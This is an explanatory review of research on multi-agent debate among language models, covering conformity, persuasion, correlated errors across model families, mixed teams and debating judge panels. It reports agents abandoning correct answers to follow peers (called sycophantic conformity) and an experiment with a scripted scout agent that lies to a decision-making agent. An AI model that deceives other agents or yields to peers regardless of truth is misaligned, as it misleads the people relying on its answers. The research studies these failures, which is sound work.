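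### When an agent changes its mind

An agent that switches sides usually writes out its reasons before it states the new answer, which makes the switch look like the result of those reasons. To test whether it is, Batra and colleagues collected responses in which an agent had changed its answer, deleted the reasoning, and forced the agent to answer immediately after reading its peers' messages. In the shop question, Agent 2 would have to answer right after reading the two messages that argue for A. If it already answers A at that point, the reasoning it would have written could only have justified the switch rather than caused it.

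For Qwen, the forced answer matched the eventual new answer in 65 percent of the switches made in debate but in only 22 percent of those made in reflection. The figures were 52 and 35 percent for Llama, and 49 and 13 percent for Gemma. In many of the debate switches, then, the agent could already give its new answer as soon as it had read its peers' answers. In the other 35 to 51 percent, the reasoning that followed may have contributed to the switch.

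Two further checks were run on Qwen. Replacing the deleted reasoning with a neutral sentence, repeated to the same length, left the gap between debate and reflection intact. Inserting the model's reasoning about a different question shrank the gap from 43 points to 5, mainly because the match rate under reflection rose to 48 percent. That reasoning contained no information about the question at hand, but many of the questions have only two options, so anything that makes an agent less likely to keep its old answer will tend to produce the new one. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the difference between debate and reflection, which appeared in all three models.

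A transcript is therefore poor evidence of why a group agreed. Agent 2's fluent explanation of why the two percentages cancel may be a justification for an answer it adopted because two peers had already given it.

### What makes a message persuasive

Batra and colleagues tested which part of a disagreeing peer's message sways an agent. They showed agents the peer's bare answer, its reasoning without the final line, or both, and measured the change in the odds of an agent choosing the peer's answer over its own previous one. With Qwen, the bare answer multiplied those odds by about 1.8 on average, the reasoning by 3.7 and the full message by 7. Reasoning also had a larger effect than the bare answer in Gemma. The test does not fully separate reasoning from answer, because an argument usually reveals its conclusion even without the last line.

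So agents respond to arguments, mostly those they read rather than those they write. This is encouraging if good arguments persuade them more than bad ones do, but the odds alone don't show whether that is true.

Agents also favour an answer they take to be their own. The researchers swapped labels so that a peer's text appeared in the prompt as the agent's own previous answer, with the wording unchanged. This multiplied the odds in favour of that text by 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the text to another place in the prompt made almost no difference. Peers overcome this initial preference by number or by argument.

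In a further test, the prompt described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, and its track record on similar questions as strong, poor or unknown. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of adopting the peer's answer by 1.7 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Changing the status from ordinary to professor multiplied them by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. A professor with a poor record persuaded all three models less than a peer with no description. People who build debates therefore have reason to be careful with role descriptions such as "senior expert", and even more careful with claims of past reliability, since the models could not check either.

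Researchers often measure a passage's influence on a language model by blocking attention, a mechanism the model uses to draw on earlier text, but this test can miss some of the influence. In Llama and Gemma, blocking all attention to the disagreeing peers removed their entire effect. In Qwen, it removed only 80 percent, because most of that model's layers carry earlier text forward in a running memory that the block doesn't reach.

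### Changes that need no peers

Agents in a debate would have changed some of their answers just by reconsidering alone, so counting every change as conformity overstates how much they conform. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, put 4,900 exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and followed up 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each agent reconsidered its original answer three separate times, once alone, once after seeing its peers' answers without their reasoning, and once after seeing both.

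Agents changed their answer in 37 percent of cases when they reconsidered alone, in 47 percent when they saw only their peers' answers, and in 51 percent when they saw the reasoning as well. The 10-point difference between the first two figures understates conformity, because seeing peers' answers also kept some agents from changing theirs. In 1,094 of the 5,200 cases, the agent changed its answer only when it saw its peers' answers, and in 581 it changed only when it reconsidered alone.

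Hao and colleagues therefore sorted the cases one by one. They counted a switch as strict conformity if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing its peers' answers without their reasoning. This happened in 960 of the 3,277 cases (29 percent) in which the agent had kept its answer alone. In another 487 cases, the agent switched only after it read the reasoning too.

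| What the agent changed after | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' bare answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning as well | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Agents that reconsidered alone corrected far more answers than they spoiled. Strict conformity corrected slightly more than it spoiled, and the switches that needed reasoning spoiled slightly more than they corrected. Some of the 960 may still be due to chance. On another set of questions, GPT-4o gave different answers to the same prompt in 22 percent of comparisons, so an agent that kept its answer once when alone might not always have done so. Wording also mattered on that set, where asking the model to "reconsider" changed 17 percent of its answers and asking it to answer again changed 9 percent.

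The same study comes closer than the earlier ones to measuring how steeply agents follow a majority. It showed four prepared peer answers to 250 GPT-4o agents that had given a wrong answer and kept it when alone, and varied how many of the peer answers were right. The agents switched to the right answer 6 percent of the time when no peer had it, 14 percent when one did, 61 percent when two did and 89 percent when three did. If agents copied answers in proportion to their share among the peers, the last three figures would be nearer 25, 50 and 75 percent. The measured figures rise more steeply than that, as amplification requires. The agents also favoured the right answer, choosing it more than half the time when the peers were evenly split.

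Agents in the ordinary debates also leaned toward right answers. At equal levels of support from peers, wrong agents adopted an available right answer in 33 percent of cases, while right agents adopted a wrong one in 24 percent. The problem was that right answers were scarce. Of the wrong agents that held firm alone, 49 percent had no peer with the right answer, and only 11 percent faced a majority that had it.

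Debate made the group's vote no more accurate than reflection did. The first vote was right on 76.2 percent of all 4,900 questions, and the vote after either reflection or full debate was right on 77.35 percent. Compared with reflection, debate corrected 107 wrong majorities but made 107 right ones wrong, and it used 57 percent more tokens. Individual agents did become more accurate on the disputed questions, from 42 percent after reflection to 46 percent after debate, but an agent that joins a majority that is already right doesn't change the result of the vote.

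Hao and colleagues also told agents not to change an answer merely because others disagreed. This raised accuracy by about 15 points among correct answers that agents were likely to abandon, but the researchers needed the answer key to find those answers. Without it, they could predict which agents were likely to switch, but barely whether switching would help. When they gave the instruction to the fifth of agents most likely to switch, it suppressed helpful and harmful switches alike and had no measurable effect on accuracy.

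### Ten agents and three ways to fail

Bertalanič and Fortuna used larger groups, each with ten identical agents. Each agent answered three times, and before its second and third answers it read shortened responses from all nine peers. In one control, the agents used reflection, which the researchers call self-correction. In the other, they read reasoning about unrelated problems. GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains exam questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and every column except the first counts the group's majority vote.

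| Questions and model | Single judge | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

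Debating Qwen agents were more than twice as accurate on mathematics as a single Qwen agent, but they did even better when they read about entirely different problems. The better of the two controls clearly beat debate in four of the six comparisons, while Llama's differences could be due to chance. Debate did noticeably worse than a single judge only for Ministral on mathematics.

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways debate can fail. In the first, which they call sycophantic conformity, agents adopt the majority answer uncritically. They report rates of up to 85.5 percent, but this overstates the problem because it counts every agent whose answer matches the previous majority, including those that held it all along. A better measure is how much more agents agree after debate than after self-correction. In the same setting, an average of 90 percent of the agents shared the most common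 answer after debate, compared with 82 percent after self-correction.

The second route, contextual fragility, is the loss of right answers when peers' reasoning fills the prompt. Ministral lost 70 percent of its right answers on mathematics but only 15 percent on the exam questions. Qwen lost 7 percent on mathematics, about the same as when it corrected itself without peers, so the peers' reasoning accounted for little of that loss.

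Part of Ministral's apparent trouble came from a limit on response length. With a limit of 350 tokens per response, 82 percent of its final responses to the exam questions broke off before the answer appeared. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut the gap between debate and self-correction on those questions from 26 points to 3. On the mathematics problems, almost every answer was readable, so the length limit doesn't explain the collapse there.

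The oracle gap measures the third route, consensus collapse. On mathematics, at least one of Ministral's final answers was right for 53 percent of the problems, but the vote was right for only 20.7 percent, a gap of 32.3 points. On the exam questions, the gap was wider after self-correction than after debate for all three models, because agents that disagree more give a wider range of answers, some of them right. A wide gap is therefore not by itself evidence against debate.

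There were 100 runs of a mathematics problem that Ministral got right with self-correction and wrong with debate. In 56 of them, most of the ten agents had begun with the right answer, so a simple vote before the debate would have been correct.

Debate also used more tokens than self-correction. On mathematics, Qwen used 18,240 tokens per problem in debate and 5,396 in self-correction, and nearly all the difference was text the agents read. Letting each agent read two peers instead of nine reduced the total to 8,251 tokens without a clear change in accuracy.

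### Stronger models

Most of these results come from small models, and GPT-4o is an old model. There is less evidence on larger and newer models, and it is mixed.

Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the mathematics test with Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than four times as large. Debate scored 58.6 percent and self-correction 63.0 percent. After debate, an average of 96.5 percent of the agents gave the same answer, and no group changed its verdict between the second and third answers. They also tried Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. On the exam questions, debate scored 90 percent, self-correction 87 percent and the first vote 86 percent. On mathematics, debate was slightly behind. With only 100 questions of each kind, such small differences are weak evidence about which method is better, but they do show that debate doesn't always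 fail.

Copies of the newer models that Hao and colleagues tested disagreed with one another less often. Five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave conflicting first answers on 141 of the 4,900 questions, compared with 1,048 for GPT-4o. When copies did disagree, though, they conformed at rates broadly similar to those of the older models. Among DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents that kept their answers when alone, about 22 percent adopted a peer's answer in debate. For Qwen3-Plus, whose copies disagreed on 337 questions, about 39 percent did. In both models the corrections and the new errors nearly cancelled out. A stronger model may therefore reduce the damage mainly because its copies disagree less often.

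Models vary more in how well they resist bad arguments. In 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, a single peer gave a wrong answer, either alone or with a plausible argument made up for that question. GPT-4o gave the wrong answer in 64 percent of cases without the argument and 87 percent with it. The argument raised the rate from 20 to 37 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23 to 54 percent for Qwen3-Plus. The selection put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, since it had itself chosen the same wrong answer in 193 of the cases. Even so, a specific false argument increased every model's error rate, which is consistent with the influence of reasoning in the experiments by Batra and colleagues.

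A more recent experiment seems at first to show the opposite of conformity. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had pairs and trios of models discuss 50 survey questions on political and social issues, under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The models were from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, along with two openly available models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

The tone greatly affected what the agents said, but they rarely changed their answers. They strongly agreed with the message they were answering in 71 to 96 percent of friendly replies, but in only 10 to 19 percent of hostile ones. In pairs, agents switched options in 4 to 5 percent of turns, and across all the groups they ended with their original option in 92 to 97 percent of comparisons. Secretly ordering one agent to oppose its partner raised the partner's switching rate only from 6.4 to 7.7 percent.

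Some of this stability comes from a lack of disagreement. Without any instruction about tone, agents strongly agreed with most of what they read, so an agent that met only support had no reason to switch. In Qian's counts, after a peer had pushed back, agents changed their conclusion in about 22 percent of turns between copies of one model, 18 percent between models of one family and 11 percent between models from different developers. These agents yielded less than GPT-4o did, but more than the headline figure suggests.

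Qian's questions have no right answers, so keeping an answer is neither good nor bad there. The other three studies measure correctness, but only on questions with short answers that a program can check. Counting switched options would miss some of the influence in open-ended work, where an agent helping to write a report or plan a project might accept one of a peer's claims and reject the rest. The three studies' main runs also use only one arrangement, in which identical agents without assigned roles all read one another's answers at the same time.

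### When agents know different things

Copies of a model that answer the same prompt have little new information to exchange. Qian suggests giving them different information, which would make the exchange more useful. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports such an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts given to all four agents favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the better one. To choose well, the agents had to treat their private facts as relevant, mention them and accept one another's. Psychologists call this setup a hidden profile, and human groups tend to fail at it because they discuss what everyone already knows.

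Over 400 trials per model, when the facts were divided among the agents, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 percent of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic found that stronger models did better, but dividing the information lowered even the best groups' accuracy by about 15 percentage points. The agents didn't vote before the discussion, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from talking and how much from starting with misleading facts.

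Another Anthropic experiment examined the danger of trusting other agents too much. One agent used reports from four scripted scouts to make decisions, such as which route to take. One scout lied at a set rate, but the reports overlapped, so a careful reader could identify the liar from the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models, a smaller Claude line, fell to 62 percent.

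The two tests need opposite corrections. An agent that doubts its peers more will resist the lying scout but may also dismiss the one peer who holds the decisive fact. Hao and colleagues' instruction against conformity had the same weakness, because it made agents more stubborn but no better at judging when to yield. The hidden-profile results suggest giving one agent all the facts, when possible, rather than dividing them among a group.

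## Agents built on the same model, and agents built on different ones

Agents that receive the same facts can still bring different knowledge to a debate if they run on different models. Models from different companies may make different mistakes, which would let agents correct each other's errors. Whether this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes and, when they don't, on whether the agent with the correct answer prevails.

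### When copies fail together

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested three debate methods on 13 sets of questions, some of them with images. In their main experiments, each team consisted of copies of one model. They also read 100 failed debates. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced one another's false assumptions, which Li and colleagues call collective delusion. In another 17, a right answer came up during the debate but was not selected as the final answer. In the remaining 18, either a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus or the discussion deteriorated into repetition and faulty formatting.

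Only a minority of these failures therefore resemble the shop question, in which two wrong agents talk a third out of the right answer. More often, it seems, no agent had the right answer. Hao and colleagues also saw this shortage of right answers with GPT-4o.

The count has no control, though, and three copies that start with the same misconception would probably still hold it after reflecting alone. The figure of 65 therefore shows how often shared mistakes lie behind failures, not how many failures the debates caused. On text questions, the consensus-seeking method of Du and colleagues beat a majority vote over five answers by 0.5 to 1.3 points for four of the five models, though it used more answers. The competitive method of Liang and colleagues did much worse. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 38 percent, compared with 51 percent for a single agent.

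### How alike different models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, the two answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picking.

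Agreeing on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict is weak evidence that two models learned their mistakes from the same source, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two strangers might both choose A in the shop question without sharing a source. The source makes little difference to a debate, since two agents with the same wrong answer will confirm each other either way.

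Models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

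Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are often right. Their measure, CAPA, removes this effect:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If each is right on 80 percent of four-option questions, both would be right 64 percent of the time and would share a wrong answer another 1.3 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent of the questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means that they agree completely.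 The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options, so a model that gives two answers 51 and 49 percent counts as similar to one that gives them 49 and 51 percent.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

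Later results suggest that the trend has continued, but they are hard to interpret. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports agreement beyond chance of 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models and 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. These figures measure agreement rather than error, and the newer models in the sample were mostly closed and often larger, so age may not be the cause of the increase. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

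Three other studies compared error correlations within and between model families. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, had seven models, each with three prompts, check statements about products, such as whether a laptop stand is silver. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using a simple classifier called a probe to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on an easier mix of benchmarks and a harder set of exam questions. The last column of the table applies the formula for effective voters to a team of three.

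| Measurement | ρ within a family | ρ between families | Three agents are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarinci and colleagues (one model, three prompts, against different models) | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.5 or 1.8 voters |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1.7 or 2.0 voters |
| Josef Chen, easier mix | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.5 or 1.6 voters |
| Josef Chen, harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1.7 or 1.7 voters |

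The rows cannot be compared because their tasks and error-scoring methods differ. Within each row, mixing model families lowers the correlation, but never close to zero. The correlation also persists in larger groups. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

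Averages over pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. When Josef Chen extended the pool to 67 models, all of them got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent) wrong. A calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. A vote cannot produce the right answer to such questions, and a debate could do so only if an agent came up with an answer that none of them had at the start.

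### What a perfect choice between two models would gain

Different models still disagree often enough to make mixing them attractive. Chen and colleagues asked six models to find mistakes in GPT-4's responses. They calculated that if someone could always pick the right model when two disagreed, errors would fall by 18 to 77 percent compared with the better model of the pair, depending on the pair and the task. The reductions tended to be larger when the two models came from different companies.

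To get such a figure, one subtracts the number of questions both models get wrong from the number the better one gets wrong. If the better model is wrong on 20 of 100 questions and both are wrong on 10, always choosing the right model when only one is correct removes 10 of the 20 errors, or 50 percent. But that requires the answer key. Without it, someone has to decide which model to believe on each disputed question, which is the problem the debate was meant to solve.

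The figure can also be large when the second model answers at random. On yes-or-no questions like these, where a response either contains a mistake or doesn't, one side of every disagreement must be right. If a coin flip replaced the second model, it would be wrong on about half of the better model's 20 errors, so the possible reduction would again be 50 percent. The range of 18 to 77 percent is therefore a ceiling on what choosing between two models could achieve, and it gives little indication of how much of that a real debate would achieve.

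Josef Chen measured how far real systems fall short of such a ceiling. On the easier mix of benchmarks, the best single model scored 92.3 percent, and choosing perfectly among the 15 models for each question would have scored 96.7 percent. On the harder questions, the figures were 85 and 97 percent. He then tested four routers, programs that choose a model for each question, on the easier mix. One achieved about 9 percent of the possible gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the other three matched the best single model or did worse. One of the routers, GPT-5-mini, read a short description of each model's strengths and sent every question to the same model.

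A router picks a model without seeing any answers, while debating agents can read each other's reasoning, so they have more information. Experiments with teams of different models can test whether the agents use that information well.

### Mixed teams in debate

The most hopeful evidence comes from *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), though its first result was discouraging. The study compared five debate methods with a single agent that reasoned step by step before answering, using four models on nine benchmarks, for 36 comparisons per method. No method was clearly better than the single agent in more than a fifth of the comparisons, and the competitive method of Liang and colleagues was not clearly better in any. A majority vote usually did better still.

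They then mixed two models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, by picking one at random each time an agent had to answer. With the procedure of Du and colleagues, the mixed team averaged 76.7 percent, compared with 74.3 for a team using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9 for one using only Llama. In the three other methods they tried, the mixed team also beat the average of the two single-model teams.

The results follow a pattern that this average doesn't show. The table lists the benchmarks by the gap between the two single-model teams, from smallest to largest.

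| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini team | Llama team | Mixed team | Mixed team against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 80.7 | 81.9 | 83.3 | +1.4 |
| AGIEval (entrance exams) | 64.3 | 62.2 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.8 | 92.9 | 92.1 | −0.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 68.1 | 63.4 | 75.8 | +7.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 62.8 | 57.1 | 65.0 | +2.2 |
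| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.9 | 88.3 | 94.6 | −0.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.7 | 84.6 | 83.5 | −1.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 56.9 | 41.4 | 54.7 | −2.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 75.4 | 57.3 | 71.1 | −4.3 |

Mixed teams beat the better of the two single-model teams on four of the five benchmarks where those teams scored within six points of each other, but lost on all four where the gap was wider. Nine benchmarks are not many, and some of the differences are small enough to be chance. Still, the pattern makes sense, because agents of similar ability can correct each other, while a much weaker agent mostly contributes errors.

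GPT-4o-mini reasoning step by step on its own averaged 77.0 percent on the same nine benchmarks, slightly more than the successful mixed team, and used less computation. Zhang and colleagues compared the mixed team with the average of the two models working alone, 72.5 percent. That comparison makes mixing look better than it would to someone who already knew which model was stronger and could use it alone.

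Li and colleagues compared mixed teams with the best single-model team. With three small models and the three debate methods, the mixed team tied once, won once and lost four times across text and image questions, but it always scored far above the worst single-model team. On text questions with Du and colleagues' method, the worst team scored 63.6 percent, while the best team and the mixed team both scored 72.9 percent. Mixing models may therefore be more useful for avoiding a bad choice when it's unclear which model suits the task than for beating a model already known to be good.

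### When a weaker partner joins

The strongest evidence against mixing models comes from Wynn and colleagues, who formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. These models differ widely in ability, and alone they answered 83, 56 and 34 percent of exam questions correctly. The researchers tested the teams on exam questions, commonsense questions and school mathematics, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Accuracy fell after debate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on commonsense questions.

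Accuracy fell even in teams where the stronger model had the majority. When two Llama agents debated with one Mistral agent, accuracy dropped from 51.8 to 43.6 percent on exam questions and from 82.6 to 75.8 percent on mathematics. When two GPT-4o-mini agents debated with one Mistral agent, accuracy on exam questions fell by only about two points, which is within the margin of error. A gap in ability can't be the whole explanation, because teams of three Llama agents also lost 3 to 4 points on every task.

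Wynn and colleagues also tried to encourage correct answers by prompting each agent to maximise its total payoff, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Agents still abandoned right answers about as often as they did without this instruction, and in many cases more often. An agent that treats its peers' agreement as evidence of correctness would still join them to earn the payoff.

These results conflict less with those of Zhang and colleagues than they seem to, because the partners were so much weaker. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that shows how ability and diversity trade off. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

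*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models from the same family each accept 20 percent of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.36, they will both accept 9.8 percent of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, with ρ = 0.26, lowers this to 8.2 percent. But if the new model accepts 30 percent of false claims, the more diverse pair shares more errors than the original, at 10.8 percent. In the reported measurements, pairing across families lowered shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with a different kind of probe it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

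Chen and colleagues found that the models' ability affected the results of debate in their error-finding task. They scored each method from 0 to 100 with F2, a measure that gives more weight to finding all the mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone and Llama 3.1 70B scored 81.7. A consensus-seeking debate between them scored 85.0, though its lead over GPT-4o-mini shrank to about one point over ten repeated runs. When GPT-4o-mini debated with a Mistral model that scored 55.0 alone, the result was 75.0, well below GPT-4o-mini's score alone.

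A vote between GPT-4o-mini and that Mistral model did even worse, at 70.1. So voting isn't always safer than discussion; it depends on whether the stronger model is in the majority. In the teams of Wynn and colleagues, two GPT-4o-mini agents outvoted one Mistral agent, and the vote was about as accurate as GPT-4o-mini alone. Discussion could only put that accuracy at risk. When one GPT-4o-mini agent faced two Llama agents, the vote tended to follow the weaker pair. Debate gave the stronger agent a chance to persuade them, which a vote does not, and it raised accuracy from 65 to 68 percent on exam questions and from 88.4 to 92.8 percent on mathematics.

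This works only if the weaker agents can recognise a good argument. In debates with two Mistral agents, the same GPT-4o-mini agent lost accuracy on all three tasks. Even after the successful debate with two Llama agents, the group answered only 68 percent of exam questions correctly, while GPT-4o-mini alone would have answered 83 percent correctly. When one model is known to be that much better, it makes more sense to use it alone.

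Most models in these debates date from 2024. The previous experiments suggest that newer models may resist bad arguments better, but their errors may also overlap more. Josef Chen, who included models from mid-2026, found that when models were equally good, a mixed group beat repeated answers from one model, but combining models rarely beat the single best one.

### Different prompts, personas and temperatures

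Using one model for all the agents is cheaper than paying for several models. Developers give the agents different roles, such as a critic and an optimist, or different instructions on how to reason. This can change what an agent focuses on, but all the agents still rely on what one model has learned.

Scarinci and colleagues compared varying the model with varying the prompt, using the same number of votes for each. Three different models with one prompt each were right on 91.8 percent of the product statements, and one model with three substantially different prompts was right on 89.9 percent. All 21 combinations of model and prompt together were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent voters. The agents voted without discussion, so the results don't show how personas would fare in a debate.

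One method that Li and colleagues tested comes closer. Its agents run on the same model but reason differently. On text questions, one works step by step, one looks for a general principle first, and one writes a small program. For all five models, this method scored 1.7 to 11.3 points lower on text than the plain debate of Du and colleagues. The likely reason is that some models are bad at some of these strategies, so assigning them can turn a good model into a weak partner. On questions with images, where the agents used other strategies, the varied teams were ahead for every model, by 0.2 to 3 points.

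Varying the temperature adds even less variety, since it doesn't change which answer the model favours. Okawa's teams with mixed temperatures remained almost as biased as before, while mixing models reduced the bias somewhat more.

If models from different companies can still make the same errors, and different prompts help only a little, it makes sense to measure how different the models are before choosing them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measure this with file compression. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs. If two responses shrink more together than separately, they share patterns of wording and structure. After correcting for length and for the characters used, they found that models whose responses had less in common were also less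 likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the association was modest. Taking into account whether the responses differed in meaning did not improve the prediction.

Teams of five selected in this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than random teams of similar ability, and slightly more right ones. Part of the reduction may come from teams that gave no answer because they reached no majority. The method needs no answer key, so it is practical for choosing a team for a new task, but Tieman and Markou tested it only on votes, not debates.

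## Panels of judges that debate, compared with a single judge

In most of the experiments so far, agents answered questions themselves, but developers also use language models to grade other models' work. A judge reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one, and developers can use its verdicts to rank models or train new ones. Such tasks often have no answer key, so a wrong verdict can go unnoticed. Letting several judges discuss a case seems a natural precaution. The most direct way to test whether discussion helps is to compare such a panel with one model judging alone.

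### A critic with orders to disagree

Ma and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 (R1-Qwen below). The judge scores both responses, and the one with the higher score wins. In each of three rounds, a critic adds objections and its own scores, and the judge keeps or revises its verdict. The critic's prompt encourages it to reach a different verdict from the judge's.

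The researchers used 480 pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and 439 pairs from CALM, a collection in which people had marked one response in each pair as better. They counted how often the verdict stayed the same after each of four changes to the prompt, such as swapping the order of the two responses.

Judging alone, R1-Qwen gave the same verdict for 77.2 percent of the 480 MT-Bench pairs when the order of the two responses was swapped. After one round with a copy of itself as critic, this fell to 69.6 percent, and it then stayed near 70. The order of the responses therefore changed the verdict for about 36 more pairs. The table gives the same measure, in percent, for every pairing of models.

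| Judge | Critic | Judge alone | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen | R1-Qwen | 77.2 | 69.6 | 70.2 |
| R1-Qwen | Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| R1-Qwen | GPT-4o-mini | 77.2 | 62.1 | 64.2 |
| R1-Qwen | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2 | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 79.3 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | 79.3 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 77.3 | 72.7 |
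| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 81.4 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |

Across both datasets and all four changes to the prompt, one round of debate lowered consistency in all 72 comparisons, by about 8 points on average. The drop was about 11 points when the judge had to reason first, 9 when the responses swapped places, 8 when one response contained padding, and 4 when the prompt included a claim that most people preferred one response. On average, consistency did not change further in later rounds.

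The choice of critic made a large difference. In the swapping test, R1-Qwen lost 2 points with Llama as the critic, 8 with itself as the critic and 18 with DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek-V3 was the most consistent judge on these pairs when it worked alone. A capable critic that follows an instruction to disagree may be better at making a judge inconsistent, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

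### What a drop in consistency means

Ma and colleagues interpret the drop as an amplification of bias. Some of it may be, but their measure can't distinguish a bias from random variation. Suppose a judge working alone gives the same verdict in both orders with probability *c*, and then gives in to the critic at random with probability *s*, whatever the order. Leaving ties aside, the two debates end in the same verdict with probability

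*c* × (1 − 2*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − *c*) × 2*s*(1 − *s*).

With *c* at 0.772, an *s* of 0.076 lowers the result to 0.696. A judge that gave in at random in one debate out of thirteen would therefore produce R1-Qwen's entire drop, without favouring the first response any more than before. Running the debate twice on the same prompt would show how much of the inconsistency is random.

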